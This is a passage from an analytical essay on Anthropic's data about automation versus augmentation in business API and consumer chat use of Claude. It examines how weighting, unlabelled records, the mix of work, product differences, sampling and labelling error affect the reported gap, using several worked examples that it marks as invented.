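| August, share of tasks with more automation than augmentation | 97.9% | 47.0% | About 51 points |
| November, automation share of all records | About 75% | 45% | About 30 points |
| November, directive records only | 64% | 32% | 32 points |
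| November, average AI autonomy from 1 to 5 | Below the chat average | 3.4 | Reversed |

The unlabelled records matter because there were more of them on the API, about 11% in August against 3.9% on chat. Leaving them out assumes that they would divide in the same way as the rest. A more cautious approach is to calculate the gap at both extremes. If all the unlabelled API records were augmentation and all the unlabelled chats were automation, the August gap would be 24 points. If the reverse were true, it would be 39 points, so the unlabelled records alone cannot remove the gap.

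Anthropic's data documentation gives two codes for records without an assigned collaboration pattern. "None" means that no pattern applied, while "not_classified" covers both records that the privacy filter removed and records that the classifier could not place. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much of "not_classified" comes from the filter.

The largest gap, 51 points, comes from counting tasks instead of records. For each O\*NET task, Appel and colleagues checked in September 2025 whether automation or augmentation was more common. This exaggerates differences, because if every task on the API had an automation share of 77%, 100% of them would count as automation-dominant. It also gives rare tasks most of the weight, since the least common 80% of tasks made up only 10.5% of API use and 12.7% of chat use.

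Appel and colleagues introduced a further distortion by entering 0% wherever the privacy filter concealed how often a collaboration pattern occurred within a task. Suppose 40 API records match one task, of which 16 are directive, 14 are task iteration and 10 are learning. The last two patterns count as augmentation, which therefore leads by 24 to 16. But if the filter hides any count below 15, only the directive records are visible, and the task appears to be entirely automated. This is more likely to happen on the API, where the 12% of records in the augmentation group were spread over three patterns. The 97.9% is therefore probably too high, though nobody can tell by how much without the hidden counts.

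Weighting has also affected outside research on the same data. *Global Automation Atlas* found that the kinds of work it rated as exposed only to substitution by AI tended to have higher automation shares in Anthropic's data. This held when every kind of work counted equally, but the estimate became imprecise when each was weighted by its share of Claude use.

The order reverses on AI autonomy, where chat users leave Claude more of the decisions than businesses do. This fits the earlier point that people can hand over a whole task with little in it to decide. The way Anthropic divides its records may also contribute. Appel and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a person working alone would need an average of 3.1 hours for the task in a chat and 1.7 hours for the task in an API record. Part of a job usually leaves less to decide than the whole job, so splitting jobs into separate requests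 could raise the automation share while lowering the autonomy score. The reversal is therefore not good evidence that businesses control the AI more tightly.

None of these measures depends on whether anybody checked the result. By contrast, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which models how firms divide work, calls a step "augmented" if AI carries it out and a person verifies the output, and "automated" if AI completes it without direct human intervention. Someone who asks Claude for a translation and then reads it through has augmented the work by this definition. Anthropic's classifier would probably label the same request directive, which counts as automation.

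The economists' main example is a data scientist who has AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and who checks only the report. The first two steps are automated and the third is augmented. If each step were one API request, Anthropic's automation figure could be 100% and the economists' 67%, even though a person had checked every finished report.

In the model, the person checks only the last step of such a chain, however long it is. A firm that moved to longer chains would therefore have a higher automation share without checking a smaller share of its finished work. The checks might still become less effective. Demirer and colleagues assume that verifying a report takes the same effort whether AI did only the writing or also the analysis, but a reader may have no way to notice that the AI used the wrong data.

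### Adjusting for different kinds of work

Businesses might automate more than consumers only because they bring different work to the AI. Sorting invoices suits delegation better than learning algebra does, whether a business or a consumer asks. Researchers can use a Kitagawa–Oaxaca decomposition to separate the effect of the type of work from the effect of how people do it.

The method needs each kind of work's share of the total and its automation rate, for businesses and consumers separately. The example below is invented.

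| | Share of API | Share of chat | Automation rate, API | Automation rate, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine production | 80% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Explanation and advice | 20% | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| Overall automation share | | | 77% | 47% |

The gap is 30 points. To find the part that comes from the mix of work, multiply each difference in shares by the average of the two automation rates, and add the results:

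(0.80 − 0.40) × 0.75 + (0.20 − 0.60) × 0.40 = 0.14

To find the part that comes from different rates for the same work, multiply each difference in rates by the average of the two shares:

(0.85 − 0.65) × 0.60 + (0.45 − 0.35) × 0.40 = 0.16

Of the 30-point gap in automation share, 14 points come from the mix of work and 16 from people handling the same kind of work differently. Both figures are averages of two calculations. If chat users kept their own automation rates but had the API's mix of work, their automation share would be 59%, which attributes 12 points to the mix. If API customers kept their own rates but had the chat mix, 16 points would come from the mix.

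The main text of Anthropic's reports does not give automation rates for each kind of work for both business and consumer use, but the published shares of work are enough to set a limit. Appel and colleagues' January 2026 report gives the following shares for November, except for the last row, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Occupational group | API | Chat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
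| Computer and mathematical | 52% | 36% | +16 |
| Office and administrative | 15% | 8% | +7 |
| Education and library | 4% | 16% | −12 |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media | 6% | 11% | −5 |
| Everything else | 23% | 29% | −6 |

For the API to have the same mix as chat, 23 of every 100 API records would have to move from the first two groups to the others. That would change the API's automation share by at most 23 points, and only if records in the first two groups were always automated and those in the others never were. If the groups' automation shares differed by a more realistic 30 points, the mix would account for about seven points of the 30-point gap between the API and chat. With the August shares, only about 12 records in 100 would have to move, so the mix could explain at most 12 of the 28 points and would more plausibly explain about four.

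These limits apply to broad groups. Within computing, API customers may mostly want bugs fixed while chat users want to learn a programming language, and a finer breakdown would count that as a difference in the work. The January report gives a second pair of figures for computing, 46% and 34%, which would lower the ceiling. The two pairs may differ because one leaves out records that matched no occupation.

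The public files allow a finer calculation. Anthropic's documentation lists the number of records for each combination of task and collaboration pattern, for both chat and the API. A researcher could multiply chat's automation rate for each task by that task's share of API traffic and add up the results. Tasks that appear only in chat or only in the API would need a separate category. The researcher would also need to run the calculation twice, counting all the hidden records first as automation and then as augmentation, because entering zeros for them would repeat the problem with the 97.9%.

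Appel and colleagues made a similar adjustment for countries in September 2025. They calculated the automation share each country would have if its users automated every task at the global rate, then studied the variation this did not explain. After this adjustment for the kind of work, countries with more Claude use per person still automated less, by about three percentage points for each additional point on Anthropic's usage index. The researchers called this somewhat counter-intuitive and speculated that culture, economic conditions or the habits of early adopters might be responsible.

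However, matching tasks does not make the cases alike. Appel and colleagues point out that one "debugging" task in O\*NET can mean correcting a small error in a function or reworking an entire codebase. If chats contain whole debugging jobs and API records contain single steps, a decomposition will attribute the difference to how people handle debugging, even though part of it comes from how Anthropic stores the work.

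Whether to adjust for the mix of tasks depends on the question. To estimate how much AI work businesses leave unattended, it makes sense to keep the actual mix, because businesses really do that work. The adjustment is needed to judge whether businesses are more careless than consumers, because a company with more invoices to sort is not necessarily more careless.

### The same output in different products

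The June 2026 edition contains a comparison of this kind, but between products instead of customers. Anthropic scored AI autonomy from 1 to 5 in Claude Code and in its conversational products, chat and Cowork. Claude Code's average was 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of the difference arose because people left more of the decisions to Claude when producing the same kind of output. The other third came from a different mix of outputs. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points.

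Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Opus, its more capable class of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, and people may trust it with more. But among conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code's average was still 0.26 points higher.

Blog posts are the clearest case because the requests were similar, yet the median was 13 rounds in conversation and one prompt in Claude Code. People who plan to delegate an article may choose Claude Code for that reason. The two groups may also edit in different places. Claude Code saves its work as files on the user's computer, so a writer can change a paragraph directly without the edit appearing in the log. A chat user may find it easier to ask Claude for the change, which the log records as conversation.

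Randomly assigning people to write the same article in one product or the other would show how much the product itself changes their behaviour. If the effect is large, much of the business–consumer gap could come from differences between the interfaces, so a similar gap could appear even if the same person used both products.

The June result seems to contradict the November one. In November, API records scored lower on autonomy than chats, but in June, Claude Code sessions scored higher than chats, even though Claude Code is a large source of API traffic. The different sample months and the many simpler programs that also use the API could explain part of the difference. Whether a whole session or a single request is scored probably matters as well. A session in which Claude builds an app involves many decisions, while one request within it may only rename a variable.

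### Who is in each sample

The "consumer" chat sample and the "business" API sample overlap, because both include work and non-work use. In November 2025, the classifier labeled 46% of chats as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. On the API, 74% of records were for work.

Suppose automation depended only on the product, so that 45% of chats and 75% of API records were automated, whatever their purpose. Pooling equally large samples of each and dividing them by purpose instead would give automation shares of about 64% for work and 55% for everything else. The gap would be nine points instead of 30, and all of it would come from workers using the API more often.

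A fairer comparison would start with the automation share of work chats, but the documentation lists no table that links collaboration patterns to purposes, only tables that link each of them to tasks. For work chats to match the API's 75% automation share, the share for coursework and personal chats would have to be only about 19%, which is arithmetically possible but seems unlikely. In February 2026, longer-standing users had a higher share of work conversations than newer users (48.9% against 41.6%) but a lower share of directive ones (29.4% against 38.1%). One would expect the opposite if work chats were far more automated, though this is weak evidence because the two groups also differ in other ways.

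The mix of chat users also changes with the season. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays and to sign-ups by more casual users.

Excluding chats on companies' Team and Enterprise plans probably makes businesses look more automated than they are, because employees on these plans work with Claude in conversation. If there were one such chat for every three API records, and these chats had the same 45% automation share as consumer chats, the business share would be 67.5% and the gap 22.5 points.

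The API sample is also incomplete, because it includes only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, while companies can also use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. The customers in the August sample accounted for roughly half of the direct traffic. The other half would have needed an automation share of only 21% for direct traffic as a whole to match chat's 49%. Such a difference would be surprising, but Appel and colleagues do not explain how the sampled customers differ from the rest.

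API customers are also unusual businesses. Appel and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025. In the information sector, one in four firms did, about ten times the rate in accommodation and food services. Around 5% of API traffic was for developing and evaluating AI systems, which may include test requests whose output no customer receives. The API figure is better evidence about software companies and other early adopters than about hospitals, hotels or law firms.

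### How many labels would have to be wrong

A sensitivity test calculates how large the labeling error would have to be to change the conclusion, without estimating the actual error. In November, about 75 of every 100 API records were labeled as automation. For the API's share to fall to chat's 45%, 30 of those 75 labels, or two in five, would have to be wrong.

| Comparison | Wrong automation labels needed to close the gap | To halve it |
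|---|---|---|
| November, all automation | 40% | 20% |
| November, directive only | 50% | 25% |
| August, all records | 36% | 18% |
| August, labelled records only | 41% | 21% |

Ordinary labeling mistakes are too rare to produce the gap. If 9.3% of the API's automation labels were wrong, the error rate that human raters found on chats, the API figure would fall from 75% to 68%, and 23 points of the gap would remain. This calculation assumes that the chat labels are right and that all the API errors overstate automation.

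A more serious possible cause is that the classifier sees each API record without the rest of its conversation, so it could repeatedly misclassify follow-up messages as complete instructions. For this to explain the whole gap, 30 of every 100 API records would have to be follow-up messages from people refining something with the AI, and the classifier would have to misclassify all of them as automation.

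Coding probably cannot supply that many. It makes up about half of API traffic, but agents send most of their requests without waiting for a person. If an agent makes ten requests for each human instruction, then about 50 of every 100 API records are coding, and only five of those come directly after a person's message. The other 45 continue work the person has already delegated, so it is reasonable to label them as automation.

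The rest would have to come from chat products that businesses build on the API. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that customer service tasks, such as help with payments and billing, were common in API traffic. A support conversation with six exchanges produces six records, five of which are follow-ups. To supply the 25 records still missing, such conversations would have to make up 30 of every 100 API records, more than half of those outside coding. The classifier would also have to have received none of the conversation history, although its feedback loop labels suggest that it received some.

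Isolated records alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could more easily explain half of it. With the same five records from coding, and again assuming every follow-up is mislabelled, conversations like these would need to make up only about 12 of every 100 API records. Appel and colleagues say that API records come from the middle of a session "in some instances", which is too vague to rule this out. The method could also understate the gap, because some of the records that fit neither group may be pieces of automated jobs.

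Correcting the labels on support conversations would not reveal more oversight by businesses, because the person who asks the chatbot to explain a charge again is the company's customer. An accurate classifier might label the exchange as learning or task iteration even if nobody at the company has read it.

### Why 75% automated and 73% with a human can both be true

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a human appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. In March, it wrote that API workflows are far more likely than chats to be directive, "with less need for a human in the loop".

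The 73% share with a human involved and the automation share of about 75% would be compatible even if they described the same records. They add up to about 148%, so at least about 48% of the records would have to be both automated and have a human involved. That combination is ordinary, since a programmer who tells an agent to fix a bug and approves its edits has delegated the whole task and is still involved in it.

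They also count different things. For example, a program that asks Claude to summarise a document without using tools adds to the automation share but not to the tool-call figure. The following example uses 1,000 invented requests and assumes one tool call for each agent request.

| Source of the requests | Requests | Labelled automation | Tool calls | Tool calls with a human involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
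| Programs that sort or summarise text unattended | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents that run unattended | 135 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| Agents given a whole task by a person | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Agents whose work a person refines | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 500 | 365 (73%) |

Every label in the table is correct, yet a person is involved in only 36.5% of the requests. The table does not show how many of those people check the work, or whether anyone later reads the 500 sorted and summarised texts.
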